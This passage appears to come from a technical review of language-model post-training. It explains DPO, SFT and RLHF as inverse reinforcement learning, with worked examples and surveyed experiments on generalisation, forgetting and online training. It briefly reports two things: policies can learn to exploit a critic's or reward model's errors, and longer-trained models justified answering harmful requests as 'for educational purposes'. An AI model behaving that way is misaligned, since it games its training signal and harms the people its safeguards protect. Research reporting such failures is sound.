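Averaged over the reference policy's responses, the implicit reward starts at zero and must become negative as soon as the policy changes. If developers first fine-tune the model on the winning responses, the reference policy's typical responses resemble the winners, so the winners must on average become less likely. Without that fine-tuning, Rafailov and colleagues found little trend in the average implicit reward. Fine-tuning can't be the only cause of the decline, though, since Razin and colleagues saw preferred responses lose probability both with and without it.

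Rafailov and colleagues suggest that DPO could also train agents that browse the web, but their derivation assumes deterministic transitions. When a search engine adds text, the token that triggers the search has the advantage r(s,a) + E[V(s')] − V(s), where the expectation is over what the engine might return. Suppose a search leads to a page worth 2 half the time and a page worth 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 1. The log-ratios then add up to 1 less than the reward minus V(x) if the search finds the better page, and to 1 more if it finds the worse one. These chance differences generally don't cancel between the two responses being compared, so the DPO loss no longer follows from the Bradley–Terry model.

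## How far SFT, RLHF and DPO are forms of inverse reinforcement learning

Demonstrations and comparison labels both record human behaviour, so IRL can in principle infer a reward from either. Zeng, Viano and colleagues use this to express SFT, RLHF and DPO as one problem: find the reward that makes the human data most probable, with the policy required to be optimal for that reward. How much this formulation adds depends on which rewards it allows.

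### SFT with an empty constraint

For demonstrations, the formulation is

maximise over r the average of log π*(y|x), where π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

This is the SFT objective with the added constraint that the policy must be optimal for some reward. It is also maximum-entropy IRL with the reference policy as the default.

If any reward is allowed, every policy with positive probabilities is optimal for its own implicit reward, so the constraint excludes none of them. Searching over all rewards is therefore the same as searching over all such policies, which is what SFT does.

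Suppose the experts in the running example write A, B and C 10%, 20% and 70% of the time. SFT gives the policy (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). At β = 1, IRL infers this policy's implicit rewards, which are log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for A, log(0.2/0.3) = −0.405 for B and log(0.7/0.2) = 1.253 for C. The optimal policy for these rewards is again (0.1, 0.2, 0.7).

The inferred rewards depend on the reference policy as well as the demonstrations. Here C's reward is 1.66 higher than B's, but with a uniform reference policy the same demonstrations would give a difference of 1.25. The experts wrote their answers without consulting the language model, so there is little reason to treat its probabilities as their default. The rewards therefore describe how the model has to change to match the experts rather than how much the experts value each response.

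The equivalence also weakens the common argument that IRL generalises better, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues support by citing the quadratic bound on compounding errors in behaviour cloning. When all rewards are allowed, IRL and SFT have the same optimum, so the objective alone cannot give IRL smaller errors. Any advantage has to come from restricting the reward or from the way training uses the model's own responses.

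### What a restricted reward adds

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, give an example with a bounded reward. The reference policy gives three responses equal probability, and the demonstrations contain only one of them. SFT pushes the probability of that response to 1. If rewards must lie between 0 and R, the best IRL can do is assign R to the demonstrated response and 0 to the others, which gives the demonstrated response a probability of

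exp(R/β) / (exp(R/β) + 2)

With R = 2 and β = 1, this is 79%, and each of the other responses has a probability of 11%. The limit helps if the pretrained model can produce good answers that the demonstrations omit, and hurts if the omitted answers are bad. At β = 0.1 it has almost no effect, because the other two responses have a combined probability of only about four in a billion.

Another kind of restriction ties the rewards of different responses together. Suppose the reward must equal θ times the number of good qualities, which is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. The best fit to the experts' shares is θ = 1.50, which gives the policy (0.085, 0.229, 0.685). No value of θ reproduces the shares exactly. This misfit removes sampling noise if the restriction is true and introduces a bias if it is false.

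In practice, the reward network scores a finished response, while the policy network generates a response one token at a time. The two may generalise differently, and recognising a good answer may be easier than writing one. This is the most plausible argument for learning a reward from demonstrations, but it is a claim about neural networks and doesn't follow from the likelihood. A separate reward model also lets the policy train on prompts that have no demonstrations.

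### Why fresh samples alone add nothing

Li, Li and colleagues also derive the gradient of the IRL objective for a policy with an implicit reward. It is

(average of ∇log π(y|x) over demonstrations) − (average of ∇log π(y'|x) over the policy's own responses)

The gradient contrasts demonstrations with the model's own responses, but the term for the model's own responses is zero on average. As we saw with REINFORCE, ∇log π averages to zero over a policy's own responses. This leaves the SFT gradient, and estimating the zero term from samples only adds noise.

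Their algorithm still differs from SFT because it reuses a batch of sampled responses for many updates and puts the contrast inside a logistic loss. Once the policy has changed, the average of ∇log π over the old responses is no longer zero, and subtracting it pushes the policy away from its earlier version.

### RLHF and the reference-policy offset

Zeng, Viano and colleagues derive RLHF's reward model from the same formula for π*. Suppose a labeller's choices follow π*, and we offer only C and B. By the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the labeller picks C with probability

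π*(C)/(π*(C) + π*(B)) = σ( [r(C) − r(B)]/β + log(π_ref(C)/π_ref(B)) )

The last term is an offset that favours whichever response the reference policy finds more likely. The formula reduces to Bradley–Terry only if the offset is zero for every pair, which requires a uniform reference policy (and β = 1, or rewards measured in units of β). In the running example at β = 1, the offset makes a clear difference:

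| Comparison | Bradley–Terry | Choice according to π* |
|---|---|---|
| C beats B | 0.731 | 0.644 |
| B beats A | 0.731 | 0.620 |
| C beats A | 0.881 | 0.747 |

No useful language model satisfies the uniformity condition that Zeng, Viano and colleagues state. But a labeller comparing two finished answers has no obvious reason to favour the one to which a language model assigns higher probability, so a uniform default is reasonable for the labeller. RLHF's reward-modelling stage is then IRL applied to the labeller, who makes a single choice between two actions. The next stage is ordinary reinforcement learning applied to the language model, whose default is not uniform.

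Keeping the offset while fitting the reward would change the final policy. When C beats B 73.1% of the time, the estimated lead of C over B becomes 1 + 0.405 = 1.405, where the added 0.405 compensates for the higher probability that the reference policy gives B. The formula for π* then multiplies by the reference policy again, which cancels this correction. The resulting policy is (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), which matches the shares in Luce's formula. Xiao and colleagues wanted this same policy when they replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus.

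DPO fits the Bradley–Terry likelihood with an implicit reward, so it is IRL applied to the labeller in the same sense. Zeng, Viano and colleagues describe DPO as dropping the requirement that the policy be optimal for some reward. As with SFT, that requirement excludes nothing if rewards are unrestricted and both the trained and reference policies give every response positive probability. Dropping it matters when the reward model could not have represented the implicit reward that DPO finds.

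### The max-min algorithm

To learn a separate reward model from demonstrations, we can turn the constrained problem into a game:

1. The log-likelihood of a demonstration is log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x). The reward doesn't affect the term log π_ref(y|x), so we can drop it. Multiplying the rest by β gives r(x,y) − β log Z(x).

2. As the section on reinforcement learning showed, β log Z(x) is the highest penalised score that any policy can achieve, that is, the maximum over π of E[r(x,y')] − β D_KL(π‖π_ref), where y' comes from π.

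3. Subtracting this maximum turns it into a minimum, so the problem becomes

max over r, min over π of: (average r over demonstrations) − (average r over π's responses) + β D_KL(π‖π_ref)

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) alternates between the two players, the policy and the reward. The policy step uses reinforcement learning to improve π for the current reward. The reward step then raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers that of the policy's responses. If the reward is linear in features, this is the feature matching of maximum-entropy IRL.

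In the running example, suppose each response has its own reward, starting at 0, and the policy starts at the reference. The gradient for the rewards is then the experts' shares minus the policy's, which is (−0.4, −0.1, 0.5). After one step of size 1, the optimal policy is (0.36, 0.29, 0.35). Repeatedly updating the rewards and then the policy brings the policy to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7).

Zeng, Liu and colleagues prove that with n demonstrations the objective differs from its ideal value by at most an amount proportional to 1/√n. Their proof assumes the reward is fixed in advance, but training selects it using the same demonstrations, so the bound is of little use for judging the learned reward.

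For a fixed set of responses, a flexible reward model could increase the plain difference in rewards without limit. The practical algorithm therefore uses the Bradley–Terry loss, with the demonstration as the winner and the language model's response as the loser. This is ordinary reward modelling on synthetic preferences, and it assumes that the demonstration is always better.

The logistic loss also changes where the algorithm settles. With unlimited data, the best reward against a policy π is log(π_E(y|x)/π(y|x)) plus a constant, where π_E is the experts' distribution. If the policy already matches the experts, all responses get the same reward, and the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference. The two forces balance at a policy proportional to

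π_ref(y|x)^(β/(1+β)) × π_E(y|x)^(1/(1+β))

In the example, this is (0.27, 0.29, 0.44) at β = 1 and (0.12, 0.22, 0.66) at β = 0.1, so a weak penalty gives nearly full imitation.

The same log-ratio appears in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier to distinguish expert responses from the policy's and uses the classifier's output as the reward. TextGAIL (2021) applied this to text.

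### SPIN

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, avoid the separate reward model. Their method, SPIN, substitutes an implicit reward into the reward step, just as DPO does for preferences. In round t, the current policy π_t writes a response y' to each demonstration's prompt, and training minimises

−log σ( λ log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − λ log(π(y'|x)/π_t(y'|x)) )

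where y is the demonstration and λ plays the role of β. This is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the winner. In the next round, the new policy writes the losing responses and also becomes the reference. The moving reference removes the pull towards the starting model that the max-min algorithm has with a logistic loss.

Chen and colleagues derive SPIN as a game between successive versions of one model and prove that training can stop only when the policy matches the distribution of the demonstrations. SPIN therefore has the same target as SFT, which they acknowledge limits its performance.

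They also show that exact minimisation in one round leads to

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) × (π_E(y|x)/π_t(y|x))^(1/λ)

The log-ratio between the policy and the experts' distribution is thus multiplied by 1 − 1/λ each round, up to a constant. It shrinks only if λ is greater than 1/2. In the running example:

| λ | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.27, 0.29, 0.44) | (0.17, 0.25, 0.58) |
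| 1 | (0.10, 0.20, 0.70) | (0.10, 0.20, 0.70) |
| 0.1 | almost always C | almost always A |

With λ = 0.1, the policy overshoots the experts' preference for C, and correcting this makes it overshoot further in the other direction. Real training stops well before the exact minimum, so a small λ need not be this harmful. Chen and colleagues note that a larger λ makes training more stable as the policy approaches its target.

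### AIHF: demonstrations and preferences together

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, fit one reward to both kinds of data. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), maximises

w × (log-likelihood of the demonstrations under π*) + (Bradley–Terry log-likelihood of the preferences)

where π* is the optimal policy for the reward. The algorithm is the max-min algorithm with real preference pairs added to the reward step. Setting w to zero separates the reward from the policy and gives RLHF. Substituting the implicit reward and dropping the optimality constraint gives the DPO loss plus an SFT term, as in RPO.

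In a simplified setting with a few fixed responses, the usual sequence of SFT followed by RLHF multiplies the policy learned from demonstrations by the exponential of the reward learned from preferences, while AIHF pools the demonstrations and preference comparisons. Suppose response C appears in 700 of 1,000 demonstrations and response B in 200, but C wins 4 of 10 comparisons with B. Pooling gives C to B odds of 704 to 206, or 3.42. RLHF at β = 1 multiplies the demonstrators' odds of 3.5 by 4/6 and gets 2.33, so ten noisy labels change the policy substantially.

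The advantage of pooling is less clear when the two sources agree. If the comparisons also imply strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, AIHF returns (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). RLHF in effect squares these numbers and gets (0.02, 0.07, 0.91), which raises the expected true reward from 1.6 to 1.89. AIHF more reliably estimates how often people choose each option, but the goal may not be to match those frequencies.

### Experiments with demonstrations only

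Zeng, Liu and colleagues compared their IRL method with SPIN, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already fine-tuned on UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated with OpenAI models. MT-Bench scores answers to 80 multi-turn questions on a ten-point scale. The RewardBench columns test the learned reward for the IRL method and the implicit reward for the starting model and SPIN.

| Model | MT-Bench | RewardBench average | RewardBench chat | RewardBench safety |
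|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.37 | 55.91% | 37.29% | 62.15% |
| SPIN, round 1 | 6.16 | 43.80% | 31.01% | 61.66% |
| SPIN, round 2 | 3.29 | 38.89% | 22.35% | 52.04% |
| IRL, round 1 | 6.33 | 68.45% | 83.38% | 50.16% |
| IRL, round 2 | 6.60 | 69.78% | 79.61% | 48.92% |

SPIN's collapse in the second round does not appear in the other studies. Chen and colleagues trained a different fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, and its MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78. Its average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. Li, Li and colleagues started from the same model as Chen and colleagues, and two rounds of SPIN raised the average from 59.48 to 61.02. In the experiment by Zeng, Liu and colleagues, the average fell slightly over two rounds, from 60.03 to 59.84. The collapse may therefore reflect the checkpoint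 or the training settings. One possible cause is overshooting of the kind shown in the table for λ.

The IRL method also generated 32 responses per prompt, picked the ones with the highest and lowest learned rewards, and trained on those pairs with DPO. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of an explicit reward from the benefit of choosing among many more responses.

The safety column shows a limit of rewards learned this way. The reward model becomes much better at judging ordinary chat, but its accuracy on safety falls to about chance. It learns to distinguish UltraChat's answers from the language model's own, so if the two differ little on safety, it cannot learn to judge safety from these data.

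In another experiment, Zeng, Liu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, its win rate against a 6.9-billion-parameter model rose from 24% after SFT to 33% after IRL. The larger model had been trained using human preference labels and had written the 10,000 demonstrations. The method therefore needed no new preference labels, but it relied indirectly on those used to train the larger model.

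The evidence that frequent sampling helps is weak. Li, Li and colleagues varied how often their algorithm draws new responses, and their best run on the 7B model averaged 61.03 on the leaderboard, compared with 61.02 for two rounds of SPIN. They also trained a smaller model with an explicit reward on 10,000 dialogues, and it scored higher than SFT on helpfulness and harmlessness. However, they used the same reward model to select the demonstrations and to score the results.

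Even so, these methods seem to improve a model more than further SFT on the same demonstrations does. Chen and colleagues found that second and third passes of SFT over the full dataset improved the leaderboard average by no more than 1%, while SPIN's first round, on a quarter of the data, added 2.66 points. That round also performed about as well as DPO training on 62,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4. Since SPIN and SFT have the same ideal target, the gain must come from limited data, limited models or the path that training takes. The test scores also do not measure how closely the model matches the demonstrations.

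*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) applies IQ-Learn, an IRL method that can learn from a fixed dataset without generating new responses. IQ-Learn learns a soft Q-function, which gives both a policy and a reward for each token. According to Zeng, Viano and colleagues, this kind of offline IRL kept the model's answers diverse while maximising task performance. Measuring diversity is useful here because a method could also raise test scores merely by concentrating probability on the experts' favourite answers.

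### Experiments that add preferences

Li, Zeng and colleagues tested AIHF on a 7B Mistral model with 61,100 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and 208,000 UltraChat demonstrations. They also compared its reward model with two others on RewardBench:

| Reward | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average, including ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 55.92% | 64.14% | 47.33% | 51.21% |
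| Bradley–Terry reward model | 56.58% | 63.69% | 69.22% | 71.15% |
| AIHF | 55.37% | 63.98% | 76.75% | 72.63% |

The large gap is between DPO's implicit reward and the two explicit reward models. Adding demonstrations raised the average by only 1.5 points over Bradley–Terry, and the gain came from reasoning. The 208,000 demonstrations also gave AIHF more training data, so the difference may be due as much to the extra data as to joint training.

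With smaller Pythia models, AIHF scored higher than RLHF on the same data while staying closer to the starting model. It kept this lead when the researchers varied the ratio of demonstrations to preferences. A learned reward model scored the outputs, so these results have the same weakness as other tests without human raters.

### Learning to reason from expert solutions

Reasoning is a more promising use of IRL, because the demonstrations may leave out part of what the model has to produce. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) starts from questions with expert answers and trains a policy that writes out its reasoning before answering. SFT on the answers alone gives no direct guidance on the reasoning. Maximising the likelihood of an expert's answer would require summing over all the lines of reasoning that could lead to it, which is impossible to compute. The paper instead trains a critic to distinguish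 the policy's answers from the expert's, and rewards the policy for answers that the critic cannot tell apart from the expert's. Both the policy and the critic learn by reinforcement learning, and the method needs no automatic checker.

Sun and van der Schaar had already used a classifier trained on demonstrations to choose among a model's responses. *Escaping the Verifier* trains the critic and the policy together. The method therefore applies to questions whose answers a program cannot check, but the policy can learn to exploit the critic's errors, just as it can exploit a reward model's.

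*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses demonstrations to learn a reward for the reasoning process itself. Its method, R-AIRL, uses one critic to train the policy, rank finished solutions and locate errors at individual tokens. The last two uses require a reward that can score solutions other than the expert's. A policy trained by SFT provides only its log-probabilities for these tasks, and those also depend on wording and length. But because of the ambiguity described in the previous section, a critic could train a good policy and still locate an error in the wrong step.

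## How the methods compare in training runs

Most controlled comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning use puzzles, mathematics or other tasks where a program can check the answer. Their results apply directly to reinforcement learning with a correct reward, but only indirectly to RLHF, because its reward model makes mistakes.

### New rules for old tasks

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which reads images as well as text, on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed instructions through real streets, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the rule. After the same initial SFT, the researchers continued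 training with either more SFT or PPO, using equal compute.

| Test with the new rule | After shared SFT | After more SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card figures count solved hands and the navigation figures count correct steps. Most of the gap between PPO and further SFT comes from the damage done by SFT, since PPO's own gains are modest. PPO's gains also depend on the training format, which let the model revise its answer after feedback from the checker. The score on the new card rule rose by 5.99 points with ten rounds of feedback and by 0.48 with one.

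PPO needed SFT as well. Without it, every run on the card game failed, because the untrained model's rambling answers earned no usable reward. PPO also couldn't fix a model that had already had too much SFT.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trace the failures to training prompts that never change. They repeated the card experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and added Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. After SFT with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", the Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none in which the prompt renamed the moves 1 to 4. When the researchers kept the new names in the prompt but accepted only the old ones as answers, the model scored 93%. It could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore the instructions, which had been the same in every training example.

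Renaming the moves at random during training raised success with numbered moves from 0 to 89%. It did not help with larger puzzles, which required demonstrations with written-out reasoning. SFT with both changes beat reinforcement learning in every test but one:

| Test | SFT, varied prompts and reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sokoban with numbered moves | 98% | 69% |
| Qwen, Sokoban with a larger grid and two boxes | 40% | 10% |
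| Qwen, cards with the new rule | 89% | 80% |
| Llama, five cards instead of four | 23% | 37% |

This is good evidence against the claim that the SFT loss itself prevents generalisation. It is weaker evidence that SFT can replace reinforcement learning, because the demonstrations came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning baseline was also poor in places. On ordinary Sokoban puzzles, the Llama model reached only 43% after reinforcement learning, compared with 92% after the simplest form of SFT. The researchers also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests.

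### How long SFT runs, and on what

Short training runs can make SFT look worse than it is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions and also tested it on other subjects. After one pass through the data, the model's mathematics scores had risen a lot, its coding and science scores had risen little, and its instruction-following scores had fallen. With further training, most of these scores dipped, recovered and ended above their starting point.

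The total number of steps doesn't explain the recovery. All three trained models in this table took 640 steps:

| Training on mathematics only | Coding | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| One pass over 20,000 problems, small batches | 45.4% | 46.8% |
| Eight passes over 2,500 problems, small batches | 51.7% | 59.9% |
| Eight passes over 20,000 problems, large batches | 55.1% | 63.3% |

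Training repeatedly on the same solutions helped more than training once on eight times as many. The content of the solutions mattered less than we might expect. Long solutions to a toy arithmetic game raised the science score to 53.0%, while NuminaMath, a public set of mathematics problems with poorer solutions, lowered it to 38.4%. Ren and colleagues point out that Wu and colleagues used data of uneven quality when they argued for Dynamic Fine-Tuning, so part of the method's benefit may have come from compensating for flaws in the data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the gap between RL and SFT to data, and narrows it in vision-language models by filtering the SFT examples.

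Smaller models copied the length of the solutions but improved little. The models trained for longer became less safe, and would justify answering a harmful request, for example by reasoning that it was "for educational purposes". Ren and colleagues' results are about SFT, so we can't tell from them whether reinforcement learning on the same problems would have achieved more.

### Forgetting

A model can lose older abilities as it learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, truthfulness and coding. Gentler training settings cause less forgetting but also less learning, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs of each method. As performance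 on the new task improved, scores on the old benchmarks barely moved with GRPO but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A low learning rate reduced forgetting under SFT, but the model failed to reach the same score on the new task, even with five times as many passes.

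The KL penalty is not the cause. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty, and when Chen and colleagues removed it from GRPO, the results hardly changed, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions.

Another difference is that reinforcement learning lowers the probability of wrong answers, which SFT never does. Shenfeld and colleagues separated this from the effect of fresh samples by comparing four methods on the science questions:

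| | Learns only from good answers | Also learns from bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the current model | REINFORCE with rewards 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Fixed dataset | SFT | SimPO |

Models trained with the two methods in the top row lost little of their old abilities, while models trained with the two in the bottom row lost more. So training on the model's own current responses is what protects old abilities. The result is also relevant to preference training, since SimPO is closely related to DPO.

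### Does KL divergence explain it?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's outputs on the new task, as measured by D_KL(π_ref‖π), where π_ref is the model before training. A fitted curve that predicts forgetting from this divergence alone explained 96% of the variation in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. Changes in the weights explained at most 58% in the classifier. These results count against the explanation in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025), which attributes forgetting to SFT's larger weight updates.

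Suppose a checker in the running example gives 1 to either polite reply, B or C, and 0 to the curt reply A. Any policy that never gives A has a perfect score. Of these, the one closest to the reference policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), in the sense of the smallest D_KL(π‖π_ref), drops A and keeps B and C in proportion. This gives (0, 0.6, 0.4), with a divergence of 0.69. SFT on demonstrations that all happen to be C gives (0, 0, 1), which also has a perfect score, but its divergence is 1.61 because it drops B as well, which the task doesn't require.

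Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient methods converge to the closest perfect policy even without a penalty, but this doesn't hold in general. If A, B and C have separate logits, the plain policy gradient raises B's logit faster than C's, because the policy samples B more often. By the time A has fallen to 1%, B has reached 82% and C has fallen to 17%. In the limit the policy always gives B. Its divergence from the reference is then 1.20, which is lower than for SFT on C alone but higher than for the closest perfect policy. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, describe the same collapse in their own model when there is no KL penalty, and recover the proportional solution by letting the penalty approach zero without reaching it.

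The best evidence for the KL explanation is an experiment in which SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels for the image classifier were closest to the original model's predictions, then used those labels for SFT. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting, so the trade-off depends on the distribution a model learns, not on the algorithm used to train it.

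Two other findings are harder to explain by KL divergence. Chen and colleagues tried SFT on the original model's own correct answers. This form of SFT has the ideal target, because Shenfeld and colleagues prove that sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers produces exactly the closest perfect policy. It still forgot much more than GRPO at a similar gain, perhaps because a finite set of samples represents the distribution poorly, particularly at the high learning rates that SFT needed. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, a 2026 study of models' internal circuits, found that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better than SFT despite a larger KL divergence in the model's outputs. KL divergence is probably a useful predictor of forgetting, but one with exceptions.

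### One peak or two

Chen and colleagues show when SFT does not forget less than a mode-seeking method. We would expect it to forget less because the section on SFT described the two directions of the KL divergence as mass-covering and mode-seeking, and SFT tries to cover everything.

One analysis represents old knowledge and the new task as two peaks of a distribution. If the model is a single bell curve centred on the old peak, it has to stretch or move to reach the new one. By the time it overlaps 90% more with the new peak, SFT has lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak and reinforcement learning has lost 0.70. If the model already has two peaks, reinforcement learning can move the second to match the new task and leave the first almost unchanged, while SFT moves probability from the first to the second and loses 0.12 of its overlap with the old peak. A large language model surely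 resembles the second case more than the first.

This picture leaves out how much the outcome depends on the training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that, in a similar model with two peaks, the old peak vanishes at the optimum of SFT on new data alone. It also shows that mixing in old data prevents this, since the old peak keeps exactly the share λ if a fraction λ of the examples are old. Reinforcement learning does better in this model partly because its target already includes the old behaviour.

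Chen and colleagues substantially reduced forgetting by generating fresh SFT data at the start of each pass, which takes much less compute than sampling at every step.

### When reinforcement learning forgets too

The most recent of these comparisons, by Cheng and colleagues, found more mixed results. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics, using GRPO on 48,000 problems or SFT on 40,000 solutions written by Qwen3-32B. GRPO improved mathematics in both models, but on many other tasks the same training data made one model better and the other worse. SFT caused broader losses and lowered Gemma's scores on everything outside mathematics. But the Qwen model did better on a hard science benchmark after SFT than after GRPO.

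The teacher was a larger Qwen model, which may be why its solutions suited the Qwen student better. Training length may also matter. SFT ran for 1.5 passes, or about 117 steps, whereas Ren and colleagues trained the same Qwen model for 640 steps and found the worst results early in training.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. A common measure is Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p each time, the chance of at least one success is

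1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 0.5% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Its average success in one attempt rises from 25% to 45%, while Pass@1024 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. A rise in one-attempt success with a fall in Pass@1024 was the most common pattern in the experiments, especially in mathematics. On a planning task where the Qwen model rarely succeeded, however, both measures rose, one-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and Pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%.

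A comparison of the solutions suggests why. Over 240 questions, the trained model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24 before training. About 13% of its responses used a strategy that the original model had not used in its 16 attempts at the same question. These strategies may not be new, because one that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 attempts 44% of the time.

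### DPO against PPO

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO, but PPO did better in two studies from 2024. In one, Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on HH-RLHF, a public set of helpful and harmless dialogues. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO won 42% of comparisons, tied 28% and lost 30%. They also found that PPO depends on details that are easy to get wrong, including large batches and normalised advantages, so DPO may have won some earlier comparisons because PPO was badly tuned.

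*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) varied the preference data, algorithm and reward model one at a time when training a 13-billion-parameter model. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm, with better preference data improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. A larger reward model improved mathematics by up to 5% but made little difference elsewhere.

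PPO differs from DPO both in its loss and in training on fresh responses, so these comparisons don't show which difference matters. Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the two by running DPO on fresh responses. On both mathematics and open-ended instructions, this online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, as did a version that refreshed its responses only occasionally. All three clearly beat DPO on a fixed dataset. The gap between DPO and PPO in the 2024 comparisons therefore seems to have come mostly from the use of old or fresh data.

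### Why fresh responses help

Raheja and Pochhi describe a version of iterative DPO by Xiong and colleagues that alternates between generating new preference data with the current policy and running DPO on that data. A reward model usually labels the new pairs.

The theory of coverage gives one reason to expect a benefit, but it isn't the full explanation. Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*, compared the two kinds of training at equal KL divergence from the starting model, with a separate preference model as the judge. Online training was better. They then tested several explanations:

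- **Coverage.** They gave the offline method the responses that the online run had generated, in shuffled order. It still did worse, although it had now seen the same responses.
- **Quality of the data.** Better responses in the fixed dataset didn't close the gap.
- **The loss function.** The gap appeared both with losses that contrast two responses and with losses that don't.
- **Size.** Larger policies didn't remove it.

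They also found that the offline policies were better at classifying which of two responses people prefer, but worse at writing good ones. DPO's loss measures only classification, so it can fall while the text gets worse, as happened in the examples of likelihood displacement.

The shuffling test shows that a response's usefulness depends on when in training it is used. A response is informative when the current policy is likely to produce it, because correcting it then changes what the policy does next, and it is less useful a thousand steps earlier or later.

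### Why learn a reward first?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that the success of online training is puzzling, because the human labels are the only source of information about what people want. The policy's new responses add none, and the reward model that scores them was trained only on the same labels.

RLHF and DPO are equivalent if the reward model can represent exactly the implicit rewards of the policies the language model can represent. Both methods then fit the same reward to the labels and, with perfect optimisation, arrive at the same policy, so the two-stage method cannot do better than DPO. In the experiments on summarising Reddit posts, however, the two-stage method did do better. Both the offline and the online runs used DPO's loss, and the policy and the reward model started from the same checkpoint.

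Their explanation is that judging is easier to learn than generating. A reward model only has to give good summaries higher scores, and a fairly simple function may be enough for that. A policy has to give higher probability, at every token, to the continuations that lead to good summaries. In the notation of the section on inverse reinforcement learning, its log-ratios contain the values V(s) of all the partial texts as well as the reward, and these values may be complicated even if the reward is simple.

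RLHF can need fewer comparisons because it considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. The data needed to choose among candidates typically grow with the logarithm of their number. If there were a thousand candidate rewards and 10³⁰ candidate policies, the natural logarithms would be 6.9 and 69, so RLHF would need about a tenth as many comparisons as a method that chooses a policy directly. Reinforcement learning then turns the reward into a policy, which takes computation but no further labels.

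Swamy and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the difference in difficulty between writing a summary and judging one. In one test the summaries were two words long, so writing them was about as easy as judging them. In another, the reward was the overlap with a human-written summary, so judging a summary required knowing roughly what the person would write. In both cases online training lost its advantage.

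Coverage theory also predicts that the gap should close in the first test. There are only about 2.5 billion sequences of two GPT-2 tokens, so a fixed dataset covers two-word summaries far better than longer ones. The second test is stronger evidence because its summaries kept their normal length, which makes its result harder to explain by coverage.

### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

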